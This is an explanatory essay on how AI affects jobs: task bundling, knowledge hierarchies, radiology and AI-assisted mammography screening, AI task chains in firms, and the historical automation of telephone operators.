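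The model is about tasks, so hard *cases* protect people in it only when they hold the tasks together. Garicano gives three things that can hold tasks together, and only one, unpredictable demand, involves hard cases. Another is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better, and Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) suggests that programmers may debug code faster if they wrote it themselves. The third is the difficulty of assigning blame.

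Garicano's own example of travel agents shows that the strong part of a job can pay well after automation but may employ few people. Online booking took over most of what travel agents did. Their employment is more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano reads this as the machine taking the weak part of the job and leaving the strong part. Some of the rise in earnings may instead reflect lower-paid agents leaving, as with the accounting clerks.

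"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper, put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 percent. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show their number growing by 5 percent by 2034 while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6 percent. Accountants interpret the law for a particular client and sign the result, whereas clerks record transactions, a task that a firm can hand to software without changing the rest of its work.

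### The argument of *Messy Jobs*

The three economists' book extends this reasoning to the whole labour market. Its central idea is an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can finish the work without a person. Below the threshold AI helps workers, as cruise control helps a driver, and above it AI replaces them. Messier jobs have a higher threshold.

*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk at Princeton, sorts jobs into three tiers. Jobs in the bottom tier consist of clean tasks whose results are easy to verify, and the price of this work collapses quickly. Garicano's example is long-haul driving, which he thinks is protected mainly by regulation. Most careers are in the middle tier, where thinking is bundled with social and physical work. Jobs in the top tier depend on authority and relationships.

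Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) includes one of Garicano's examples of a messy job, the head of engineering at a factory, who chooses staff and machines, plans where the machines go, and negotiates with workers and bosses. AI might do most of these tasks well separately, but each decision affects the others, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in that factory. Someone also has to decide matters that no contract covers, such as which of two tradesmen gets access to a wall first. Garicano argues that people accept such decisions from someone who can be sued, sacked or blamed, and that no equivalent arrangements exist for AI.

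It's easy to confuse tasks with jobs, even in government. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, recalls that in March 2025 the British prime minister said officials shouldn't spend time on tasks AI could do as well and faster, and that in the same week a minister said the number of civil servants would fall. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, which was about tasks rather than jobs.

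Garicano himself says that messiness alone is a poor defence against automation. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano's example of a receptionist, whose visitors all want something different but who may still lose the job to a kiosk because little of the work is intellectually demanding. So unusual cases protect a worker only if they are also difficult.

The theory behind the book raises a more serious problem. It draws on Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because arranging everything through markets is costly, and on Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how finely they divide their work. Garicano imagines a historian who knows only 13 May 1775 and would have to consult the experts on 12 and 14 May about everything. But a historian working with AI could ask it about those days with little effort. If tasks are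 bundled into jobs because coordination is costly, AI should break up those bundles by making coordination easier. Garicano himself regards unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation. He and his co-authors also find that productivity rises most when jobs are split up, which gives firms a good reason to do it.

Bundles also matter less if AI can do every task in them. In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, Serôdio defends the bundle argument and adds that firms hire people partly because nobody can write a contract for every eventuality. But Serôdio accepts that firms will still automate a job once AI does all its tasks more cheaply. An AI that handles a whole call, including a difficult account problem, replaces the person without splitting the bundle, so there is no handover cost.

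Coyle (2026), in *A big catch-up*, highlights the book's point that demand for some services, such as filling out tax forms, is soon met. Garicano also acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Until there is, people may call a bundle "strong" only because the job has lasted.

### How firms redraw jobs

A firm can also reassign tasks among its workers. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which firms group tasks into jobs and the most expert task in a job sets its wage. Giving an easy task to an expert wastes expensive time, but a lower-paid worker would have to reconstruct what the expert already knows. Firms divide tasks between jobs at the point where these costs balance.

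Suppose a fraud investigator earns $100 an hour and a clerk $30, and each case includes an hour of paperwork. The investigator's paperwork costs $100. A clerk who needs three hours to understand the case before doing the paperwork would work four hours and cost $120, so the investigator keeps it. If an AI summary cuts those three hours to one, the clerk costs $60, and the firm splits the job by giving the clerk the paperwork, even though AI hasn't automated it.

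When AI takes over a task, the effect on jobs in Gans's model depends on what the operator needs to know. If anyone can enter a standard form and get a standard answer, the remaining tasks split into separate jobs. If the operator has to know the case, the person who already knows it keeps the task and may take on others. That can leave a colleague without work. For example, a senior lawyer who reviews documents with AI keeps a broad and interesting job, while the junior who used to review them loses theirs.

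Near the best dividing line, moving a task from one job to another hardly changes a firm's costs, so a firm can change people's work a good deal to save very little. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans pointed out that this also changes which skills the market rewards, so a skill that used to count for nothing can become the main thing an employer pays for. His essay on the last ten per cent gives the example of a hospital whose software starts to read images. The hospital could have its radiologists supervise the software as well as advise other doctors, or it could hire a separate specialist to supervise it.

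AI can lead firms to merge jobs as well as split them. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, the wage bill for a job is the total skill its tasks require multiplied by the total time they take. Suppose registering a claim requires skill worth 1, investigating it requires skill worth 3, and each takes an hour. One worker doing both costs $4 \times 2 = 8$, while two specialists cost $1 + 3 = 4$, because neither is paid for a skill while not using it. The firm will use specialists as long as handing over the claim costs less than the 4 it saves in wages. If AI halves the time for both tasks, one worker costs 4 and two specialists cost 2, so splitting the work saves only 2. If a handover costs 3, the firm would have used specialists before but now merges the two jobs.

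### Passing hard cases up

Firms were separating easy problems from hard ones long before AI. In 2000 Garicano published a model of what economists now call a knowledge hierarchy. Learning to solve rare problems is expensive, so it would be wasteful for everyone to do it. Instead, workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a smaller group who know more, called solvers. A junior handler who asks a senior colleague about the sublet flat is escalating a problem in this way.

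If workers pass up a share $h$ of their cases, and each takes the solver a fraction $m$ of the time that a worker spends on a case, one solver can support

$$N = \frac{1}{h\,m}$$

workers. With $h = 0.2$ and $m = 0.25$, that is 20 workers. If the workers learn to solve half of the problems they used to pass up, it becomes 40. The solver's knowledge is worth more when it serves more people, but the firm needs only half as many solvers for the same volume of cases.

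Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs put AI into this hierarchy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024). In their model, computing power becomes AI agents with a given level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can act on their own as workers or solvers, while non-autonomous agents can only advise a person.

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Ide and Talamàs find that whether people handle the hard cases depends on how advanced autonomous AI is. When it is basic, it does the routine work and people move into solving what it can't, as the hard-case argument predicts. Firms then become smaller and less productive. When it is advanced, people move into routine work and pass their exceptions up to the AI, and firms become larger and more productive.

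Ide and Talamàs conclude that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who get cheap AI workers whose problems they can solve. People who know less than the AI have to compete with it. Non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, because it answers their questions without being able to take their jobs. Total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so a rule that always required a person in charge would help less knowledgeable workers but lower total income.

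These hierarchies depend on recognizing which cases are hard. In Garicano's model, a junior handler knows when a problem is too hard and asks for help. If software settles the sublet-flat claim with full confidence, the claim never reaches a solver.

### Radiology as a test

Radiology seems to offer the strongest evidence that hard cases are difficult to split off from easy ones. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would, within years, read scans better than radiologists did. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, an AI model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. Yet Mousa found in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that demand for them was at a record high, with American training programmes offering 1,208 posts in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A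 decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that their average salary in 2025 was $571,000. Hinton later told the New York Times that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

#### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI is the best test of whether software can separate easy scans from hard ones. In Sweden, as in most European programmes, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022 researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.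 According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

About 90 percent of the scans went to a single reader, so every 100 women needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200. That is close to the 44 percent reduction the trial measured. Radiologists also found 29 percent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

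Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening is better. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20 percent or more, as it was designed to do, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups.

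The software was therefore good enough to decide which scans needed a second opinion. But a radiologist still read every scan, so MASAI can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and a sorting tool, but not as a replacement for radiologists. Software working alone found about 73 percent of cancers and wrongly flagged about 76 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 per 1,000 in each arm of MASAI. The populations differ, so the comparison is loose. Accuracy also varied so much between studies that the reviewers advise every screening programme to test the software on its own patients first.

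Programmes outside the trial have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reading work fell by about a third in Denmark, and that screening in Germany detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without. Radiologists in these programmes were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences may explain part of the gain.

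#### Radiologists working with AI

Another way to combine people and software, besides sorting scans, is to show radiologists the software's predictions. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history.

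The patient's history made diagnoses more accurate, which supports Garicano's claim that context from one part of the job improves another. The AI predictions did not improve accuracy on average. They helped when they were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated them as independent evidence although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital would do best to give each case to either a radiologist or the software, and only rarely to both.

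That counts against the view that radiology is a strong bundle. A hospital following this advice would split the cases between software and people, and the need to consider a patient's history would justify giving people more of the cases only until software could read the history too.

#### What keeps radiologists in work

Rare cases explain only a small part of the demand for radiologists. A 2013 study that timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals found that they spent about 36 percent of their time reading images. Suppose AI read nine scans in ten alone, and each of the rest took three times as long as the average scan. Reading would then take about 11 percent of the old hours, while other work, such as advising surgeons, treating patients and teaching, would still take 64 percent. Reading hard scans would make up about a seventh of the remaining work, though some of the advice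 to surgeons is needed only because a scan was hard. Radiologists who read scans from home for remote services spend much more of their time on images, and would be far more exposed to automation.

Growth in the number of scans can make up for the lost hours. If AI cut reading by 44 percent, as in MASAI, a hospital would need about 16 percent fewer radiologist hours per scan, and 19 percent more scans would keep all its radiologists busy. That much growth is easy to reach. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that recent guidelines recommend extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies, and that programmes are already short of radiologists. AJMC's *Change is Coming* reports that Gommers hopes AI will free radiologists for other work and shorten waiting times.

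Some of the evidence for a radiologist shortage concerns the people who perform scans. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, point to a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the images, so Hinton's forecast was not about them. High pay for radiologists also partly reflects limited supply, since training takes years and the number of posts is restricted.

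The law affects radiologists' jobs at least as much as the work itself does. Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that radiology is a poor guide to other occupations because American patients can't legally choose software in place of a radiologist. Mousa also describes malpractice policies that exclude diagnoses made by software alone, so a hospital that let AI sign its reports would carry the risk itself. Every scan needs a radiologist's signature, and this leftover task protects jobs however few scans are hard, but only until legislators change the law. The signature also means little unless the radiologist could catch the machine's mistakes, a skill that Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, wants training to preserve.

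Radiology work has already been splitting between specialists for reasons unrelated to AI. Interventional radiologists use live images to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery, which is some of the hardest work in the field to automate. According to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026), the share of American radiologists who do none of this work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, so more of them now depend on reading images.

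How hospitals pay for reading scans could matter before any law changes. Wendie Berg, a breast-imaging specialist, warned in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) that breast radiologists' pay could change dramatically, because it increasingly depends on the volume of work they do. Suppose an easy mammogram takes one minute to read, a difficult one takes six, and a tenth are difficult. A radiologist reads 40 an hour. If software took all the easy ones, the radiologist would read ten an hour and, at a flat fee per scan, earn a quarter as much for harder work. The fee would have to quadruple to keep hourly pay the same, because the easy scans had been subsidising the difficult ones.

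## How reorganised work removes the need for a person

Many firms can reduce the number of hard cases they handle. An insurer that spends two hours on every claim involving a sublet flat can ask about subletting when it sells the policy, refuse to cover it, or pay small claims without looking into them. The office then has fewer hard cases and needs fewer people, even though the software is no better than before. A hospital has less freedom because it can't choose which patients fall ill, so it has to deal with difficult scans as well as easy ones.

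### Changing the surroundings

In a 1960 essay, Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, tried to predict which work people would still be doing in 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) revisits the essay. Simon wrote, "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." He meant that engineers can make a machine flexible enough to cope with an unpredictable world, or simplify its surroundings until it needs very little flexibility.

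Langlois illustrates this with travel across nineteenth-century America. Early explorers relied on human legs, which can manage almost any ground. Railway companies flattened the ground and laid tracks, because a locomotive is fast and powerful but can't step over a log. Autor made the same point half a century after Simon and called changing the surroundings to suit the machine "environmental control". Cars depend on it too, and roads, car parks and other hard surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the United States, roughly the area of Ohio.

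Robots fit windscreens to new cars in factories, where every car arrives in the same position. A technician usually replaces a broken windscreen, which involves removing the damaged glass and preparing a frame that may be bent or rusty.

Autor's main example was the warehouse system from Kiva, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Warehouse workers used to walk among the shelves looking for goods. In a Kiva warehouse, robots slide under the shelves and carry them to workers who stay in one place, while a laser pointer shows each worker which item to take. The robots only have to move identical racks across a flat floor. Deutsche Bank analysts estimated in 2016 that the system cut the time from order to dispatch from more than an hour to about 15 minutes, and operating costs by about a fifth.

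When Autor described the system, only people handled the goods. But bringing every shelf to a fixed spot also makes the remaining work easier to automate, since a robot arm no longer has to find its way around the building. Amazon has since introduced arms that do some of the picking.

Langlois gives a reason to expect some human work to survive. A fast, inflexible system is very sensitive to any remaining variation, so firms surround it with adaptable people, such as maintenance crews, schedulers and managers. In this view, firms never eliminate uncertainty but only pass it up to people with broader skills. A doctor does something similar by turning a patient's confusing symptoms into a diagnosis that nurses and pharmacists can act on.

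That is a good argument that some people will remain, but it is little help in estimating how many. Langlois's figures for pin-making suggest that the number can be very small. In Adam Smith's time, ten workers made about 48,000 pins a day. By 1980, one person could mind 24 machines that together made about 6 million a day. That person still dealt with jams and breakdowns, but output per worker was more than a thousand times higher.

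### Changing what the firm offers

Pins are also a standard product, so nobody has to make a new decision about each one. Services can be standardised too, for example with an insurance policy that covers the same risks for every customer.

A firm can also charge more for anything unusual. The US Postal Service adds a surcharge to letters that its sorting machines can't process, such as those with square envelopes or clasps. In 2025 the surcharge was 49 cents, on top of a 78-cent stamp. The surcharge helps to pay the people who sort those letters, but that work disappears if senders switch to ordinary envelopes.

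Refusing unusual requests is a more certain way to reduce the work left for people. If 10 of the claims office's 50 weekly hard claims involve sublet flats, an insurer that stops covering subletting saves 20 hours a week, a fifth of that work.

Another option is to let the customer do the work. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek studied American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992, when many switched to self-service. Self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service ones. Pumping took just as long, but drivers did it unpaid. An online claim form can shift work in the same way by making the customer choose the cause of damage from a list. Customers know their own circumstances, so they can often classify an odd case in seconds when a handler would need several phone calls.

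Finally, a firm can accept some mistakes. In a 2022 survey by Adrian Beck, who studies retail losses, shops estimated that theft and customer errors at self-service checkouts caused as much as 23 percent of their unexplained stock losses. Many kept the checkouts anyway, since the savings on staff can be larger than the losses. Similarly, if an insurer's claims handler costs $40 an hour, a two-hour investigation costs $80, so the insurer would rather overpay a claim by $50 than investigate it, however confusing the claim is. A firm will therefore pay someone to handle a hard case only if a mistake would cost more than that person's time.

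### Why growth makes this worthwhile

Most of these changes have a large one-off cost. Railways, for example, were worth building only once enough people were travelling west. Suppose the insurer spends $200,000 rewriting its policies and forms, and this prevents half of the 50 weekly hard claims. The insurer saves 50 hours of work, or $2,000, a week and recovers its money in about two years. An insurer with ten times as many claims would recover the $200,000 in ten weeks.

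Cheaper services attract more customers, who bring more hard cases, but a larger number of hard cases also gives a firm more reason to prevent them. This weakens one of the more hopeful arguments about automation, that growing demand will keep people employed on hard cases. A small insurer might keep employing someone to deal with odd claims because it has too few to justify changing how it works.

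### Giving AI a whole run of steps

Firms can also remove a person from work that arises in every case. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a paper by Mert Demirer and four colleagues that they revised in October 2026, explains how. In their model, a product requires a fixed sequence of steps, and a firm can have each one done in one of three ways:

- A step is manual if a person does it without AI.
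- It is augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result.
- It is automated if AI does it and passes the result straight to the next AI step, without anyone checking.

An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as a chain, and the data scientist would then read only the draft report.

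If a check fails, AI tries again from the start of the chain. Suppose it takes a person $t$ minutes to give the instructions and check the final result once, and AI succeeds at each step with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_n$. The expected human time for the chain is then

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n}$$

A longer chain is more likely to fail, but each attempt still needs only one check, which takes the same work whatever the chain's length.

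#### A worked example

Suppose processing a claim takes three steps: gathering the documents, deciding whether the policy covers the loss, and writing the decision letter. AI succeeds at these steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.8 and 0.95, and a check of its work takes 10 minutes. A person needs 20 minutes for the first step, 6 for the second and 20 for the third.

The coverage decision alone takes a person 6 minutes by hand, while using AI would take $10/0.8 = 12.5$ minutes of checking. But the firm cares about the time for the whole claim.

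| Who does what | Calculation | Expected human minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | $20 + 6 + 20$ | 46 |
| AI does the first and last steps, and a person makes the coverage decision | $10/0.95 + 6 + 10/0.95$ | 27.1 |
| AI does the first two steps as a chain, then the last one separately | $10/(0.95 \times 0.8) + 10/0.95$ | 23.7 |
| AI does all three steps as one chain | $10/(0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.95)$ | 13.9 |

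The full chain takes about half as long as the arrangement that gives each step to whoever is better at it. With a person in the middle, someone has to check the documents before the decision and the letter after it. Removing that person eliminates a check as well as the six minutes. Even a person who could make the coverage decision instantly wouldn't keep the job, because the two checks alone would take 21 minutes.

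AI doesn't have to be good at the middle step for the full chain to beat the arrangement with a person in the middle. AI only has to get the coverage decision right more than about 41 percent of the time. In the paper's example, AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 percent of the time, yet the full chain takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 minutes when each step goes to whoever is better at it.

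When work is a chain of steps, a person can lose a step they do better than AI simply because AI does the steps on either side of it, so comparative advantage may not protect their job. Simon relied on comparative advantage when he predicted that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, there would be fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

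The chain also affects pay, because in the model a firm needs only enough human skill to check the last automated step. If anyone can judge whether the letter is acceptable, the insurer no longer has to pay for someone who understands coverage.

#### What happens to the hard cases

In the model, AI's failures are random, so another attempt may succeed. In hard cases, though, AI often fails the same way each time. If it misunderstands the sublet flat, it will probably misunderstand it again.

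Suppose AI always gets the coverage decision wrong on one claim in five and always gets it right on the rest. Suppose also that the checker recognises a hard claim after one failed attempt and switches back to the arrangement with a person in the middle. Routine claims take about 11.1 minutes each and hard ones about 37.1, so the average is 16.3 minutes. That is longer than 13.9 minutes but still much shorter than 27.1.

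The person now makes the coverage decision on one claim in five instead of every claim, although AI is no better at making that decision than before. Someone still has to check every claim, but this may be a different person on a different salary.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the checker catches every failure and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking one step. The second isn't critical here, because the final check could take up to 19.5 minutes, nearly twice as long as assumed, before the arrangement with a person in the middle became cheaper. The first matters more, because a wrong coverage decision can lead to a clear letter, and a checker who reads only the letter may approve it. Part of the saving would then come from accepting more mistakes.

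The value of practice, the subject of *Workflows and Automation*, might give a firm good reason to break the chain of automated steps and leave some decisions to people. Checkers may need practice too, since it is hard to spot bad coverage decisions without experience of making them.

#### Where a step sits in the process

The benefit of having AI do a chain of steps depends on the order of the work. The paper describes a process with four steps, two of which are easier for AI. Each easier step takes 8 minutes by hand, or 6 minutes to check if AI does it, and AI succeeds 70 percent of the time. The other two steps take 6 minutes each by hand, and AI usually fails at them. If the easier and harder steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the process takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

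Hard steps therefore protect the people who do the easier steps between them. Two jobs with the same exposure to AI can face very different risks if the exposed steps are consecutive in one and scattered in the other. The paper assumes the order of steps is fixed, but a firm may be able to make automation pay by rearranging them, for example by collecting every document before anyone makes a decision.

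As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, small improvements in AI can cause sudden changes. In a two-step example, the firm first uses AI only for the easier step. Once AI's general quality passes a threshold, the firm has AI do both steps in sequence, even though it still gets the harder one right only about 40 percent of the time. The worker who does the harder step could lose it without any sign that AI had become good at it.

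### Evidence that firms use chains

Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas on two sets of data. One was O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks across more than 850 occupations. They combined it with human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and records of which tasks people used Claude for. O\*NET doesn't give the order in which people do the tasks, so they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in order.

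The other set came from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members have listed the steps of common business processes, such as ordering supplies, in order. It contained 13,482 steps in 525 groups but no information about AI use, so the researchers copied that information from O\*NET tasks with similar wording. Only 15 percent of the steps had a close enough match, and the researchers counted the rest as not using AI.

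Runs of consecutive tasks done with AI were longer on average than chance would predict. The average run was 1.45 tasks in the occupation data and 1.16 steps in the business processes. Both averages were higher than in almost all of 1,000 random reorderings, but the difference was small in the business processes, where the random average was 1.09. Most runs were a single step, so long chains were rare.

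Next they compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was too. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when they compared only tasks within the same family of occupations, or of the same detailed type. That is still noticeable, since people used AI for only about 13 percent of all tasks in the database. Whether tasks two places away were done with AI made almost no difference after these adjustments. The business processes had too few matching steps for this test.

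The third test was whether firms use AI less when the exposed steps are scattered. Business processes whose exposed steps were one standard deviation more scattered had a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower, even after allowing for the number of exposed steps. In the occupation data the effect was close to zero. The researchers think this is because the order of the steps was recorded for the business processes but guessed for the occupations. That is plausible, but the business-process result also varied from 0.11 to 0.63 depending on how strictly they matched the wording.

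The guessed order is a serious weakness, because every test depends on which tasks are next to each other. Given 345 documented processes with their tasks shuffled, GPT-5-mini put 70 percent of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance, and recovered the exact order in 24 percent of processes. On records of work that organisations had carried out, it ordered 79 percent of all pairs correctly, but accuracy ranged from 96 percent for traffic fines to 49 percent for domestic travel claims.

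A language model might also put tasks about similar subjects next to each other. People tend to use AI for certain subjects, so this alone could create runs of AI tasks. Asking for the order in ten ways gave similar results, but that shows only that the model is consistent. The business processes are better evidence because people wrote down the order of the tasks.

Neither data set shows whether anyone checked the work between steps. Someone who uses Claude for two consecutive tasks and checks both is not using a chain. The data therefore fit the model but don't show that firms are removing checks. The researchers describe their results as associations, not proof of cause and effect.

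### Reorganising takes time

The model assumes firms quickly find the cheapest arrangement, but real organisations can own a technology for years without changing how they work. In a 2010 paper, Garicano and the economist Paul Heaton studied American police departments between 1987 and 2003. Departments that bought more computers didn't have lower crime or solve a larger share of crimes. Some looked worse, because computers helped them record more of the crimes people reported.

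Computers were linked to better results only in police departments that also changed how they were run. The best-known example is Compstat, which New York's police introduced in 1994. Senior officers met regularly to study recent crime figures, local commanders had to answer for what was happening in their areas, and the department used the figures to decide where to send officers. Well-run departments may have been more likely to adopt both computers and Compstat, so some of the improvement may have come from good management in general.

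If a firm buys AI and cuts no jobs for a few years, that is weak evidence that the people who handle its hard cases are safe, because the firm may not have reorganised yet. But reorganisation doesn't always mean fewer people. The police departments used computers to direct their officers better, not to replace them.

### What firms cannot reorganise away

The law can force a firm to keep a person in the process, as it does with the radiologist's signature. If a regulator required a person to approve every coverage decision in the earlier example, the chain would have to stop there for a check, and each claim would take 23.7 minutes instead of 13.9. European data protection law protects less work, because a human has to review some important decisions that a computer made alone only if somebody asks.

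Liability protects jobs only when mistakes are expensive, as when a cancer is missed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave wrong advice about fares for bereaved relatives. If such a mistake costs US$600 and happens once in a thousand conversations, it adds 60 cents to the cost of each one. A minute of an employee's time at US$40 an hour costs 67 cents, so the airline would save money by paying for the mistakes instead of having an employee spend a minute on each conversation.

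Customers may also go elsewhere. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, announced in 2023 that it would remove self-service checkouts from all but two of its 28 shops, partly because customers found them slow and impersonal. Banks have had more success moving customers from branches to mobile apps. People are more likely to accept a standard service if it is quicker or cheaper, or if all the competitors have made the same change.

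When a firm refuses hard cases, some may go to other firms. The owner of a sublet flat, for example, may buy cover from a specialist insurer whose staff handle only such cases. Some of the work then moves to people who are better at it, though the industry may need fewer of them because the cases are pooled.

Some hard cases are also beyond any firm's control. An insurer can exclude subletting, but it can't sell much home insurance without covering fires. A robotaxi company can choose which streets its cars use but can't prevent a power cut. Police forces and emergency departments have even less choice, because they can't turn people away for having an unusual problem.

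## What happened to jobs that were partly automated

Telephone operators, bank tellers, flight engineers and call-centre agents lost part of their work to machines. For each job, this section covers which tasks machines took over, which tasks remained, how many people the remaining work employed and for how long, and what ended or preserved it. In most of these cases, the difficulty of the remaining work affected employment less than the cost of reorganising around the machine and the number of customers who still needed the service.

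### Telephone operators

In the early decades of the telephone, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator plugged a cable into a switchboard to connect the two lines. AT&T and its local companies ran most American telephones. By the 1920s AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators, nearly all of them young women, made up more than half its workforce.

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, and the system later developed from it let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial. Yet AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it did not replace its last local operators until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute the delay partly to how much of the business depended on operators and partly to the small size of most local markets.

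#### Why replacing one task was so hard

Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets AT&T used to bill customers, looked up numbers, and helped in emergencies. Dial service required new telephones, new directories, rewired exchanges, and sometimes new buildings. Regulators had to approve new prices, and customers had to accept doing some of the work themselves. In large cities, telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which callers couldn't dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits.

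Feigenbaum and Gross point out that once telephone companies had dial equipment, they separated the operators' tasks without much trouble and gave the remaining ones to other workers. So the operators' job was not a strong bundle, in which one worker's tasks are too costly to separate, though it might look like one. The costly links were between switching calls and the rest of the company.

Their model shows how such connections can delay automation. One central task, such as switching calls, is part of every activity in the firm. Automating the central task, or the activity's own task, lowers the activity's cost by $\alpha/2$. The firm saves a further $\beta$ if both use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. Relative to a starting cost of 1, the cost of each activity is then

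- $1-\beta$ if everything is manual,
- $1-\alpha/2$ if the firm automates only the central task,
- $1-\alpha-\beta$ if it automates everything.

If $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these costs are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.5. Replacing only the operators would raise costs by 6 percent, even though the machine is cheaper than they are. Changing the whole business would cut costs by 37.5 percent, not counting the price of the equipment. A firm in this position may automate nothing for a long time and then change almost everything. So the fact that a company hasn't automated an apparently easy task doesn't show that people do it better.

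#### The jobs that lasted longest

By the late 1910s automatic switches matched operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T began advising its companies to use them in large cities. It had a strong reason to do so, because the work of connecting calls by hand grew much faster than the network. A network with $Q$ subscribers has

$$\frac{Q(Q-1)}{2}$$

possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of manual switching rises in proportion, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. An AT&T executive warned in 1930 that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

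Dial service saved very little in small towns, and fewer of them had it. Of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of the next 400 and 7 percent of the rest.

Feigenbaum and Gross call this slow spread "the long tail of diffusion". The last places to be automated came last because they were small, not because their calls were difficult. Operators on Santa Catalina kept their jobs until 1978 because only about 2,000 people lived there. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976, and Australia in 1991, so the delay wasn't unique to AT&T.

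Where dial service arrived, some operators stayed to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. Feigenbaum and Gross compared census records for cities before and after the change and found that the number of operators fell by nearly half. Older operators lost fewer jobs than younger ones, which suggests that the remaining calls needed more experience.

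Hard cases preserved some jobs for a while, but many of the calls operators still handled weren't hard. An ordinary long-distance call needed an operator only because the equipment couldn't yet connect it, and AT&T began letting customers dial such calls themselves in 1951.

#### What became of the operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed individuals from one census to the next to find out what happened to the women who lost their jobs. They used family trees from a genealogy website to match the records, because many women changed their names when they married. They then compared operators with very similar working women, in cities that switched to dial service and cities that didn't.

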